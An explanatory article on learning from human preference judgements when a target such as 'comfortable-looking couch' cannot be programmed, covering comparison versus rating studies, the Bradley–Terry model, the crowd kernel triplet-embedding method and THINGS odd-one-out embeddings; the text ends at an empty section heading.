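# Learning from human preferences when the target cannot be written as a program

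## What it means that a goal cannot be written as a program

Learning from human preferences is a family of computing methods in which people's judgements replace a written definition of the goal. A program shows people things and uses their reactions to sort what it has or to make something better. Since the 1990s, researchers have used the approach to search image collections, breed pictures, train simulated robots and, more recently, tune language models.

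Finding a couch that looks comfortable is a typical goal that cannot be written as a program. Most people can look at photographs of two couches and pick the more inviting one. If asked for their rule, they will mention thick cushions or soft fabric, but it is easy to find a couch that has both and still looks uncomfortable. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (Tamuz, Liu and colleagues, 2011) gave judging whether a couch looks comfortable and whether a joke is funny as examples of tasks at which people far outdo machines. A system's target is the property it is meant to find or produce, which people can judge without being able to define.

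### Uncomputable goals and unwritten ones

The phrase "cannot be written as a program" has a strong reading and a weak one, and people easily confuse them.

On the strong reading, "cannot be written as a program" means that no such program can exist. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine whether any given program will ever stop running. Suppose such a tester existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite of the result, looping forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The tester would be wrong about this program either way, so no such tester can exist. Mathematicians call a property like this uncomputable.

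On the weak reading, a suitable program exists in the mathematical sense, but nobody knows how to write it. Judging whether a couch looks comfortable is an example. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, can take about 10^24,082 different forms. Because that number is finite, a program could in principle hold a table with one verdict for each picture. Nobody will ever fill in the table, but because it could exist, the couch problem is not one of those that Turing showed no program can solve. Whether a program will stop has an exact definition but no general test, while whether a couch looks comfortable has no definition but can be judged by any passer-by.

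Learning from preferences deals only with unwritten goals. It offers no help with uncomputable ones, since people cannot answer those reliably either.

Whether a goal can be written as a program also changes over time. *Measuring Human-perceived Similarity in Heterogeneous Collections* (2018), a follow-up to the work of Tamuz and colleagues, argued that images were a poor showcase for their method because software could already detect faces and recognise tie patterns quite well. Learning from human judgements can also produce a program for the target. A system that has learned from enough judgements contains a program that approximately tests for the target, though nobody wrote down its rule.

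### What a person can supply instead of a definition

A person who cannot define the target can demonstrate it, for instance by steering a robot arm through a graceful movement. They can give a score, such as 4 out of 5, or say that A is better than B without scoring either. They can also contribute a new candidate for others to judge, which is useful where no program makes decent candidates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists further kinds of feedback, including corrections, descriptions in ordinary language and emergency stops.

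Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but they require someone who can perform the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, which a person can recognise is moving well but cannot show how to move. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a learner struggles to surpass its demonstrator, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. For example, someone who drives fast may prefer a robot taxi that drives cautiously.

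That leaves scores and comparisons as ways of judging. On paper, scores look better because a number from 0 to 100 contains more information than a choice between two options, and two scores can always be turned into a comparison. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested that reasoning in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted errors in both.

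| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
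| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing did better than scoring in every row. Evidently people do not compare two things by first scoring each in their heads. But the result is weaker than it looks for goals like the couch. Five of the tasks have correct answers, and the widest gaps are among those. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between people. For taglines, the task nearest to pure taste, the error was two percentage points lower with comparing. Comparing probably saves time partly because one comparison covers two items.

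Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to rate paintings from 1 to 5 and then to compare the same paintings in pairs. The specialists used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem because a harsh judge and a generous one can both prefer the same painting. They also partly avoid the problem of a judge whose leniency drifts over time, a possibility that *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) raises. The specialists agreed more on the order of the paintings when they compared them than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which reaches 1 when all judges produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. They had all rated the paintings before comparing them, so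 familiarity may account for some of the difference.

The comparisons took 108 expert-hours and the ratings took 7. Fifty paintings need only 50 ratings, but they form 1,225 pairs, of which the specialists judged about half. Triplet queries, such as "is a more similar to b or to c?", grow even faster in number, with 58,800 possible for 50 objects. Researchers are therefore interested in active query selection, which means choosing the next question by how much its answer is likely to help.

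People also often say that ranking is less tiring than scoring, and Tamuz and colleagues give reduced fatigue as a reason for asking triplet queries. The evidence is mixed. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated clips of a simulated agent's behaviour, filled in a standard workload questionnaire, and generally did not report that rating was difficult. But people who find rating easy may still do it inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts in existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of such pairs. Some of those gaps may be deliberate, since the prompts were similar but not identical.

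A comparison doesn't record how strong a preference is. "A is better" can mean slightly better or much better, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that people preferred the output of language models trained on answers that included strength. In the analysis by Shah and colleagues, the error of the final estimate shrinks at the same rate as answers accumulate, whether or not they include strength. Comparisons are therefore worth using when each one is accurate enough to make up for how little information it contains.

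### What the machine does with the answers

That depends on what the machine has to produce, which may be a map of similarities, a way of behaving, or new objects.

The standard tools for representing similarity are the embedding and the kernel. An embedding places objects as points in space so that similar objects lie near each other. For example, a couch might be at (1, 0), an armchair at (0.8, 0.6) and a bar stool at (0, 1). The inner product of two points, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results, is 0.8 for couch and armchair, 0.6 for armchair and stool, and 0 for couch and stool. A kernel is the table of inner products for every pair. If the rows of a matrix M are the points, the kernel is K = MMᵀ, and K determines the points up to a rotation or reflection of the whole set. The squared distance between a and b is K(a,a) + K(b,b) − 2K(a,b), which gives 0.4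 for couch and armchair and 2 for couch and stool. A learner starts with answers such as "the armchair is more like the couch than like the stool" and looks for points that fit them.

For behaviour, the setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns from the results. In each state, the agent takes an action and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions it passes through. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. In a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 for stepping onto the last, the policy "always go right" produces the trajectory square 1, right, square 2, right, square 3. Later rewards usually count for less, say by a factor of 0.9 per step, so this trajectory's total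 reward, called its return, is 0.9. A trajectory that first doubles back from square 2 to square 1 has a return of 0.9³, about 0.73. The agent learns by searching for the policy with the highest expected return. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces only the written reward function, using people's comparisons of trajectories instead.

Many systems create new objects with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on breeding. Suppose a list of numbers describes a drawing of a flower: five petals, length 3, curl 2. An innovation operator makes new candidates from scratch, by mutation (six petals instead of five) or by recombination (the petals of one parent with the curl of another). A selection operator, usually a formula, decides which candidates survive and reproduce. If nobody can write that formula, a person can pick the prettier flowers instead, and if no program can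 make worthwhile candidates, people can make those too. Researchers use the term "human computation" for a program that hands some of its steps to people.

### From utilities to the Bradley–Terry model

Even the same person can answer the same question differently at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot replies, then chose again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect, and it suggests that a choice is best described by a probability that approaches one half as the options become closer in quality.

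The usual description gives each option a utility, an unobserved number for how good the judge finds it. When choosing between A and B, with utilities a and b, the judge forms an impression of each equal to its utility plus a separate random error, and picks the option with the higher impression. The probability of picking A therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of the standard formula for this probability, including one that assumes the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the lopsided bell curve that often appears when one takes the largest of many random quantities.

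Write α for exp(a) and β for exp(b). With Gumbel errors, the chance that the impression of B falls at or below some level x is exp(−β·exp(−x)). The probability density of A's impression at x is α·exp(−x)·exp(−α·exp(−x)). A wins if its impression lands at x and B's lands lower, so multiply the two and add up over every x:

P(A over B) = ∫ α·exp(−x)·exp(−(α+β)·exp(−x)) dx

If the factor at the front were α+β, the expression under the integral would be a complete Gumbel density, with a total area of 1. The factor is α, so the area is α/(α+β). Putting the utilities back in gives

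P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of A's utility minus B's. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. So if A is one unit above B and B is one unit above C, the odds of preferring A to C are e², or about 7.4 to 1, and the model predicts 88% even if nobody has compared A with C. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. If people chose A over B 73 times in 100, the best estimate of the gap is ln(73/27), or 0.99.

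The predictions depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility doesn't change them. Comparisons can therefore rank the couches in a shop and show how far apart they are, but not whether they are all terrible. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues used some of their specialists' ratings to tie the ranking to a fixed scale.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the account of noisy impressions in 1927, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. Ernst Zermelo published the logistic formula for chess players a year later. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it is now named after them.

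The same formula works for behaviour if the return of a trajectory serves as its utility. The two walks down the corridor have returns of 0.9 and 0.73, a difference of 0.17, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the direct one 54% of the time. In practice the rewards are unknown, and a program adjusts its estimates of them until the predictions match what people chose. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) still describes the model as a necessary foundation for estimating rewards, even though the model gives each option only one utility and so fits badly when people want different things.

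### Testing a method when nobody can compute success

A chess program can be graded by its wins and losses, but a program that looks for comfortable couches has no such record, because grading it by formula would require the formula for comfort that nobody can write. Most experimenters get around this by choosing a stand-in target, a score they can compute but hide from the learner, and using it to measure how well the learner does. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on video games without letting them see the game's own reward, then checked how much of it the agents had earned. In some runs they replaced the human judge with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher hidden reward. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that such simulated judges are common because human answers arrive late, vary in reliability and need a suitable interface.

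The weakness of a stand-in target is that somebody could write it as a program, so success with it is evidence about couches or graceful movement only by analogy. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that having no reward function "is the situation where our approach would be practically useful", but for such goals they could only have a person watch the agent and judge it.

Simulated judges also differ from human ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports that people often gave different ratings to clips with nearly equal hidden reward, which a simulated judge would not do. The people may have been careless, or they may have cared about something the hidden reward leaves out. In the second case, a learner that follows their ratings faithfully scores lower on the hidden reward. The practical effect may be small, at least for the method tested there, which did only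 slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

The alternative is to check a learned score against new human judgements, but the judges' inconsistency limits how closely any score can match them. Suppose a person gives their favoured answer with probability p each time, independently. They agree with themselves with probability p² + (1−p)², so the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to a p of 0.8, under the simplifying assumption that every pair is equally hard. Even a perfect model of those people would then match only 80% of their new answers, and a model that matched 78% would have almost nothing left to learn from them.

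## The crowd kernel, a similarity measure learned from comparisons

An online shop that sells floor tiles may want to show customers tiles similar to the one they clicked on. Nobody has a formula for similarity that works for tiles, let alone one that also works for neckties. Tamuz and colleagues learned the similarity of every pair of objects in a collection from triplet queries alone. They called the result the crowd kernel because a crowd of workers on Mechanical Turk answered the queries.

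The workers saw pictures, but the computer received only an identification number for each one, so an answer looked like "17 is more similar to 203 than to 88". The method therefore gets no help from image analysis, but it needs no expert on tiles or ties, and it can pick up things that people know but that aren't in the picture. When workers compared the 26 lower-case letters, their answers separated vowels from consonants quite well, although nothing about the shape of an "e" marks it as a vowel.

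The other collections were 223 flags, 433 floor tiles and 300 products from an online tie shop. None of the experiments involved couches.

### From random questions to a map

The 433 tiles allow about 40 million questions of the form "is a more similar to b or to c?", since any tile can be a and the other 432 form 93,096 pairs. Tamuz and colleagues found that 30 to 40 questions per object were enough by their main test. At 35 per tile, that is about 15,000 answers, or one in every 2,700 possible questions.

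The workers first answered 10 triplets about each object, with b and c picked at random. A program then fitted an embedding to the answers, typically in three dimensions. It used that embedding to choose one new triplet for each object, collected the answers, and refitted the embedding to all the answers so far. After 25 such rounds, the workers had answered 35 triplets about each object.

Workers did the comparisons in batches of 50, each of which took about two minutes. Many early answers looked random, and most of the bad ones came from a few people, so the researchers limited how many batches a person could do in a day, accepted only workers with a good record, and filled a fifth of each batch with triplets on which almost everyone agreed. The comparisons cost about $0.15 per object, which would be $65 for all the tiles.

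Fitting an embedding requires a rule that turns distances into predicted answers. Write δ_ab for the squared distance between a and b. The paper's relative similarity model gives the probability that a random member of the crowd finds a more similar to b than to c as

p = (μ + δ_ac) / (2μ + δ_ab + δ_ac)

where μ is a small positive constant. Suppose μ is 0.1, δ_ab is 0.5 and δ_ac is 1.5. Then p = 1.6/2.2, or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people will choose b.

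This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with −ln(μ + δ_ab) as the utility of answering b. The two utilities in the example differ by ln(1.6/0.6), or 0.98, and the logistic function of 0.98 is 0.73.

Without μ, predictions would depend only on the ratio of the two distances, so doubling the size of the whole map would leave them unchanged, and the fitting program could produce enormous or tiny maps. Tamuz and colleagues prevent this by adding μ and requiring every point to lie at distance 1 from the origin. The constant also keeps every predicted probability below 100%. Two points at distance 1 from the origin have a squared distance of at most 4, so with μ at 0.1 no prediction can exceed 4.1/4.2, or about 98%.

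The program starts with the points in random positions and moves them to reduce the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer people actually chose. In the example, ln(1/p) is 0.32 for an answer of b and 1.30 for an answer of c. A search like this can get stuck in an arrangement that no small movement improves, even though a better one exists. However, Tamuz and colleagues prove that if people's answers follow the model for some kernel, a version of the search that handles one answer at a time will, in the long run, predict almost as well as that kernel. The theorem is about adjusting the full table of similarities, while the program usually adjusted points in a few dimensions, so the theorem supports the program's method but doesn't strictly apply to it.

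### Choosing the next question

To choose the next question about object a, the program holds all the other objects at their current positions and treats the position of a as unknown. It takes each other object's position as a possible position for a and gives them all equal weight. It then multiplies each weight by the probability of the answers people have already given about a, assuming a is at that position. If an answer has probability 0.73 from one position and 0.27 from another, the first position's weight grows by a factor of 2.7 relative to the second's.

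Entropy measures how spread out the weights are. It is 0 bits when one position has all the weight, 1 bit when two positions share it equally and 2 bits when four do. For each candidate pair b and c, the program calculates the entropy that would remain after each possible answer, averages the two according to how likely the answers are, and subtracts that average from the current entropy. The result is the expected information gain. Trying every pair would be slow, so the program picks the pair with the highest gain from a random sample.

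The question with the least predictable answer may give no clue to where a belongs. If a, b and c are unrelated, people will split evenly however often they are asked.

Tamuz and colleagues also tried a logistic model, in which p is the logistic function of K(a,b) − K(a,c). Fitting the kernel is then a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck in a second-best solution. The model also fitted the answers well and reproduced features such as stripes on ties. But it worked poorly for choosing which triplets to ask about, and they use an example about hair to explain why.

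Suppose that people differ only in hair length, and the program needs to find out whether a man's hair is 5 cm or 6 cm long. It could ask whether he is more like a bald man or a man with 11 cm of hair. It could also ask whether he is more like a man with 5 cm or a man with 6 cm. The table shows the calculations for both questions when his hair is 5 cm long, assuming that μ is 0.1 and that the two lengths were equally likely beforehand. For points at equal distances from the origin, K(a,b) − K(a,c) equals half of (δ_ac − δ_ab), and the logistic columns apply that formula to hair length.

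| Question | Relative model: chance of the right answer | Relative model: expected gain | Logistic model: chance of the right answer | Logistic model: expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald or 11 cm? | 59% | 0.02 bits | 99.6% | 0.96 bits |
| 5 cm or 6 cm? | 92% | 0.59 bits | 62% | 0.04 bits |

The man's squared distances from the bald man and the long-haired man are 25 and 36. The logistic model uses the difference, which is large, so it predicts that almost everyone will notice that he is slightly closer to the bald man. The relative model uses the ratio, which is not far from 1, so it predicts a nearly even split. Real people would surely find this comparison hopeless. A model can therefore describe existing answers well and still choose bad questions, because the choice depends on its predictions for unanswered questions.

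### How much the choice of questions saved

To measure the benefit, Tamuz and colleagues used a version of the game 20 Questions. One part of the system secretly picks an object from the collection. Another part gets the answers to 20 triplet questions about it and ranks the whole collection from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the secret object's place in the ranking, so moving it from 4th to 2nd counts as much as moving it from 40th to 20th.

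The researchers ran the test on a mixture of 75 ties, 75 tiles and 75 flags. A kernel learned from 22 triplets per object, 10 random and 12 chosen, did as well as one learned from 35 random triplets per object, so random questioning needed about 60% more answers. That figure holds at certain levels of performance, and the researchers expected little difference with very little data or a great deal.

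The mixture also suits the method, because a few early answers can establish that an object is a flag, after which only comparisons with other flags are worth making. The paper argues for choosing questions adaptively with an example in which objects fall into ℓ groups at the ends of a branching tree. Sorting n objects into the groups takes on the order of nℓ questions if the questions don't depend on earlier answers, but could take as few as n log ℓ if each answer narrows down the branch. Adapting the questions helps less when a collection has no such groups.

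A later experiment with people found that chosen triplets were no better than random ones for predicting answers that the researchers had held back. In *NEXT* (2015), Jamieson, Jain and colleagues showed 400 people triplets drawn from 30 computer-generated shapes that differed only in smoothness. The researchers compared random selection with three ways of choosing triplets, including an approximation of the crowd kernel's information gain, and collected about 4,000 answers for each method. One of the other two ways of choosing triplets may have been slightly better at finding each shape's nearest neighbour.

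Jamieson and colleagues warned that their implementation might be to blame and that this was a single experiment. But the method that may have done slightly better had clearly won in simulations where the answers contained random errors, so they suspected that such methods work badly with human answers. They also couldn't check the original result. In a reply to reviewers published by the conference NIPS, they wrote that the crowd kernel's developers could supply neither the code nor implementation details. The 60% is therefore best read as a result for one favourable collection. *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) still described the best way to choose questions when answers are noisy as largely an open problem.

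Jamieson and Nowak proved in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* (2011) that any method needs at least on the order of d·n·log n comparisons to find an embedding of n objects in d dimensions that gets every triplet right. Each answer supplies at most one bit. Adding an object to k others whose positions are known means finding out how it ranks them by distance, and the number of possible rankings grows like k to the power 2d. Identifying the right ranking therefore takes a number of bits proportional to d·log k, and summing over all the objects gives the bound. For 433 tiles in three dimensions, d·n·log₂ n is about 11,400. This is close to the 15,000 answers above, but we can't conclude much from that because the bound leaves a constant factor open.

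Jamieson and Nowak also showed that random questions need on the order of n³ comparisons, which is nearly all of them. This is compatible with a penalty of only 60% because the two results use different standards of success. The theorem requires the embedding to get every triplet right, including those where b and c are almost equally far from a. Random questions rarely settle such near-ties, but a shopper can find similar tiles without settling them.

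### What the kernel captured

A low score in 20 Questions shows that the kernel can help to find an object, but not which features people were using. To identify those features, the researchers labelled some objects by hand, for example as striped or not striped. They then trained a support vector machine, which fits a flat boundary between two groups of points, on the objects' positions in the embedding. In leave-one-out testing, they trained it on all the labelled objects except one, used it to classify that one, and repeated this for every labelled object.

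| Collection | Feature | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | Ornate | 4.1% |
| Ties | Bow tie or necktie | 0.0% |
| Ties | Multicoloured or plain | 0.5% |
| Flags | Striped | 0.0% |
| Letters | Vowel | 4.0% |
| Letters | Short or tall | 5.3% |

The errors are low partly because the researchers often picked easy objects for the test. They removed flags that someone might call either striped or unstriped, and left out the letter y. They chose objects by how clear the label was, without regard to the kernel, so they did not rig the result. However, the table doesn't show how the kernel handles doubtful cases. The vowel error is one mistake in 25 letters, with c classed as a vowel. Calling every letter a consonant would have given an error of 20%.

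People can name and label all six features, so these are stand-in targets. The vowel result is the most informative because the workers had to use knowledge they already had.

### What 58% agreement means

It isn't obvious that people can meaningfully say whether the letter e is more similar to i or to p. On random triplets of letters, two people gave the same answer 58% of the time (±2 points), compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 65% for tiles and 68% for ties.

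A footnote in the paper equates the 58% with about 25% noise, on the grounds that if 75% of people favour b, two people agree with probability 0.75², or 0.56. This leaves out the chance that both favour c, which adds 0.25² and brings the total to 62.5%. If every triplet split the crowd in the same proportion, 58% agreement would mean a 70/30 split, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. On the same assumption, the split would be about 77/23 for tiles and 80/20 for ties.

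The crowd surely doesn't split the same way on every triplet, though. People might be unanimous on 16% of the letter triplets and evenly divided on the other 84%, which would also give 58% agreement. Even a perfect model could then predict only 58% of individual answers, compared with 70% if the split were the same on every triplet.

### "Which would be the best substitute?"

Some disagreement comes from the wording of the question. Workers complained about being asked only which object was more similar, and often wanted to know what "similar" meant. Tamuz and colleagues give the example of comparing a white man with a black man and a white woman. Some people will put gender first, some will put skin colour first, and some will think the question has no answer. The researchers suggest asking instead which of the two someone would be more likely to mistake for the white man at a distance.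 That gives people a situation to imagine, and may lead more of them to use the same feature.

For ties, workers were told that a shopper wanted the tie at the top but it was unavailable, and they clicked on the "best substitute". This wording suits a shop, but a different wording can produce a different kernel from the same pictures. For example, asking which two people are most likely to be related would work badly for a tool that finds a particular face, because relatives can differ in age and gender and workers might ignore both. *Learning Concept Embeddings with Combined Human-Machine Expertise* (Wilber, Kwak and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar point about food. Guacamole looks like wasabi but tastes nothing like it, so workers need to be asked about taste if the kernel is meant to capture it.

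Tamuz and colleagues did no experiments on wording, and their evidence that workers preferred more specific questions is anecdotal. But the wording clearly helps define the target. Somebody still has to decide that the shop wants substitutes, even though the shop cannot write a program for "a good substitute".

The model also assumes that all users are identical, which the researchers say is for convenience. A 70/30 split between b and c may mean that each person would choose b 70% of the time, or that 70% of people always choose b and 30% always choose c. The model assigns the same probability in both cases and therefore produces the same map. If half the workers match faces by gender and half by skin colour, the fitted map will be a compromise that may suit neither half. This problem arises whenever a system pools people who differ.

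### Earlier and later triplet embeddings

Agarwal, Wills and colleagues (2007) had already shown, in *Generalized Non-metric Multidimensional Scaling*, how to fit an embedding to triplet comparisons that may be incomplete and contradictory. They had 75 people compare pictures of the same model rabbit rendered in 55 materials, and collected 15,000 answers to triplets chosen at random from some 78,000. Their program required the farther object to be farther by a fixed margin and penalised any shortfall. It gave no probabilities, which the crowd kernel needs to calculate information gain. The embedding got 21.3% of held-back answers wrong, while distances calculated from physical measurements of the materials got 37.5% wrong. Two people disagreed on about 17% of triplets, and Agarwal and colleagues took this as the lowest error possible. But if all triplets are alike, 17% disagreement means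 that people split about 91/9 on each one, so a perfect model could have reached an error of about 9%.

Later work changed the rule that turns distances into probabilities. In *Stochastic Triplet Embedding*, van der Maaten and Weinberger (2012) objected that the crowd kernel's fitting procedure makes its largest corrections for the answers that the map violates most, which often come from people with unusual views. Their method, t-STE, is meant to disregard such answers. It also continues to pull similar objects together after the map satisfies a triplet. They tested it on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with triplets computed from pixel distances instead of human answers. In two dimensions, all the methods they compared predicted between 63% and 66% of held-back triplets, but the maps differed much more in which images they placed next to each other. Guessing each digit from its nearest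 neighbour gave the wrong digit 66% of the time on the t-STE map and more than 80% of the time on the others.

The two methods are more alike than that result suggests. For two-dimensional maps, the usual t-STE formula reduces to (1 + δ_ac) / (2 + δ_ab + δ_ac), which is the crowd kernel's formula with μ set to 1. Wilber and colleagues were apparently the first to point this out. It is also not settled whether t-STE handles unusual answers well. *Low-dimensional Data Embedding via Robust Ranking* (2016) reports that it performs poorly with noisy answers, because the penalty for a violated triplet has no upper limit and a few bad answers can dominate the fit. *Not All the Same* (2024), a study of how people judge the similarity of video game images, nevertheless used t-STE because its participants disagreed so much.

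None of these changes to the formula helps with an object that nobody has compared. If the shop adds a tile to its 433, the computer receives only the number 434, which gives it no basis for placing the tile. Wilber and colleagues tested a case with few comparisons, using 2,000 images of digits and 1,000 triplets that marked prime numbers as more like each other than like the rest. With t-STE alone, the images that had too few triplets ended up in effectively random positions. Adding distances computed from the pixels placed those images near others that looked like them, and still kept the primes together. This approach needs the image data, as does any method that predicts similarity for new images. The crowd kernel uses only comparisons, so the shop has to pay people another $0.15 for every tile it adds.

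## Human odd-one-out judgements and image models

To place tile number 434 without paying anyone, the shop would need a program that predicts from a picture how people would compare it with other pictures. One way to build such a program starts with THINGS, a research project based on photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. Psychologists collected millions of similarity judgements about the photographs to learn which features of objects matter to people. Computer scientists then used the judgements to correct neural networks that process images.

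### One answer, two comparisons

In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed Mechanical Turk workers three uncaptioned photographs and asked them to pick the odd one out, the object least like the other two. If a worker shown a couch, an armchair and a bar stool picks the stool, then the couch is more like the armchair than like the stool, and the armchair is more like the couch than like the stool. One answer therefore settles two triplet queries, but it doesn't show whether the stool is more like the couch or the armchair.

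The question doesn't define "similar", but the third object narrows the meaning. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine instead. Next to a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both. The researchers drew the objects at random, which averaged over many such contexts. This average is better suited to a general account of similarity than to a shop looking for substitute products.

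The 1,854 objects can form 1.06 billion sets of three. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, reported 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people, enough to cover less than 0.5% of those sets. Even so, each object appeared in about 7,600 questions, while the crowd kernel needed only 35 questions about each tile. THINGS had the more demanding aim of identifying the features behind people's choices.

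### An embedding with readable axes

The axes of the crowd kernel's maps have no particular meaning, since rotating a map doesn't change how well it fits people's answers. Zheng and colleagues wanted each axis to stand for one feature. They required coordinates to be non-negative so that each could measure how much of a feature an object has. They also penalised the sum of the coordinates, which pushes most of them to zero. Rotating the point (1, 0) by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 0.5) and raises the sum from 1 to 1.37, so the penalty is lower for the unrotated map.

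With K(a,b) as the inner product of two objects' points, the model for three objects is

P(a and b are the most similar pair) = exp(K(a,b)) / (exp(K(a,b)) + exp(K(a,c)) + exp(K(b,c)))

This extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to three, treating each pair's similarity as its utility. For the couch, armchair and stool mapped earlier, with inner products of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the model predicts that 44% of people will pick the stool as the odd one out, 36% the couch and 20% the armchair. Doubling every coordinate changes these figures to 67%, 30% and 3%. Because the coordinates have no upper limit, the model can also represent questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

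The fitting program started with 90 dimensions and 1.45 million answers. The penalty shrank 41 of the dimensions to almost nothing and left 49, of which a typical object used 14. Zheng and colleagues repeated the fit 11 times from different random starting points. Each fit produced between 47 and 50 dimensions, but on average only about 39 closely matched between any two fits. So most of the dimensions are stable, and perhaps ten depend on the starting point.

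The program used only people's choices, not pictures or object names, yet many of its dimensions are easy to label, such as "animal-related" or "colourful". When Hebart and colleagues refitted the embedding to the full 4.70 million answers, they got 66 dimensions. Some were finer versions of the old ones, such as "plant-related" and "green", which had been mixed in one dimension.

The dimensions also depend on the collection of images. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the approach to 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "repetitive", which matters more for textures than for animals. A shop that wanted interpretable dimensions for its floor tiles would probably need judgements about tiles.

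### How close the predictions come to the ceiling

To find the best accuracy any model could reach, Zheng and colleagues put 1,000 new questions to 25 people each. After they removed careless answers, 614 questions had at least 20 answers. The most popular answer to a question accounted for 67.3% of its answers on average, so a model could do no better than that. The embedding was right 63.7% of the time and guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so the embedding achieved about nine tenths of the possible improvement over guessing. The best of several sets of word vectors, which programs derive from written text, was right 49.3% of the time.

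A harder test used 48 objects from 48 different categories. The researchers refitted the embedding without any question that contained two of the 48, then predicted people's answers to questions containing only those objects. Accuracy was 59.2%, and the predicted similarities of pairs correlated at 0.90 with the human ones. This is good evidence that the embedding can predict the similarity of pairs that nobody has compared. But people had compared each of the 48 objects with many others, so the test doesn't cover objects that are new to the system.

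Tripling the number of answers improved predictions about objects in the same category but did not raise overall accuracy. Hebart and colleagues put that accuracy at 64.1%, with ceilings of 67.7% and 68.7% on two new sets of test questions.

Hebart and colleagues also asked some people the same question twice. This helps show whether a split crowd consists of people who waver or people with firm but different views, which can't be determined with the crowd kernel. The same person gave the same answer 86% of the time. If everyone had the same probabilities p, q and r of giving the three answers, a person would repeat an answer with probability p² + q² + r², which is never more than the largest of the three. Self-agreement would then average at most about 68%. The actual figure is much higher, so people must differ from one another in stable ways, unless they remembered their answers. Memory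 may explain part of the gap, since the question came back after only 16 to 20 others. The 68% is therefore a ceiling for a single map of everybody, and separate maps for individuals might do better.

### From objects to pictures

The embedding has one point per object, fitted to people's answers about a single photograph of that object. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* points out that the photographed apple might be red when an experimenter wants to know about a green one. The study used CLIP, a neural network trained on pairs of images and text, to predict the 66 coordinates for every photograph in the THINGS database. This method can give coordinates to a picture nobody has judged.

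Image networks can also answer odd-one-out questions. A network converts each picture into a long list of numbers, called its features, and the inner product of two lists serves as a similarity score. A program finds the pair with the highest score and picks the remaining picture as the odd one out. This takes very little computation, and *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports 20 million answers generated this way.

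Image models often answer odd-one-out questions differently from people. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used the THINGS questions to test networks trained in several ways. Agreement with people ranged from 35%, barely better than guessing, to 51%. The networks had learned fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, but often missed broad ones. One network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because their colours, textures or backgrounds were similar.

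### Correcting one network and training others on its labels

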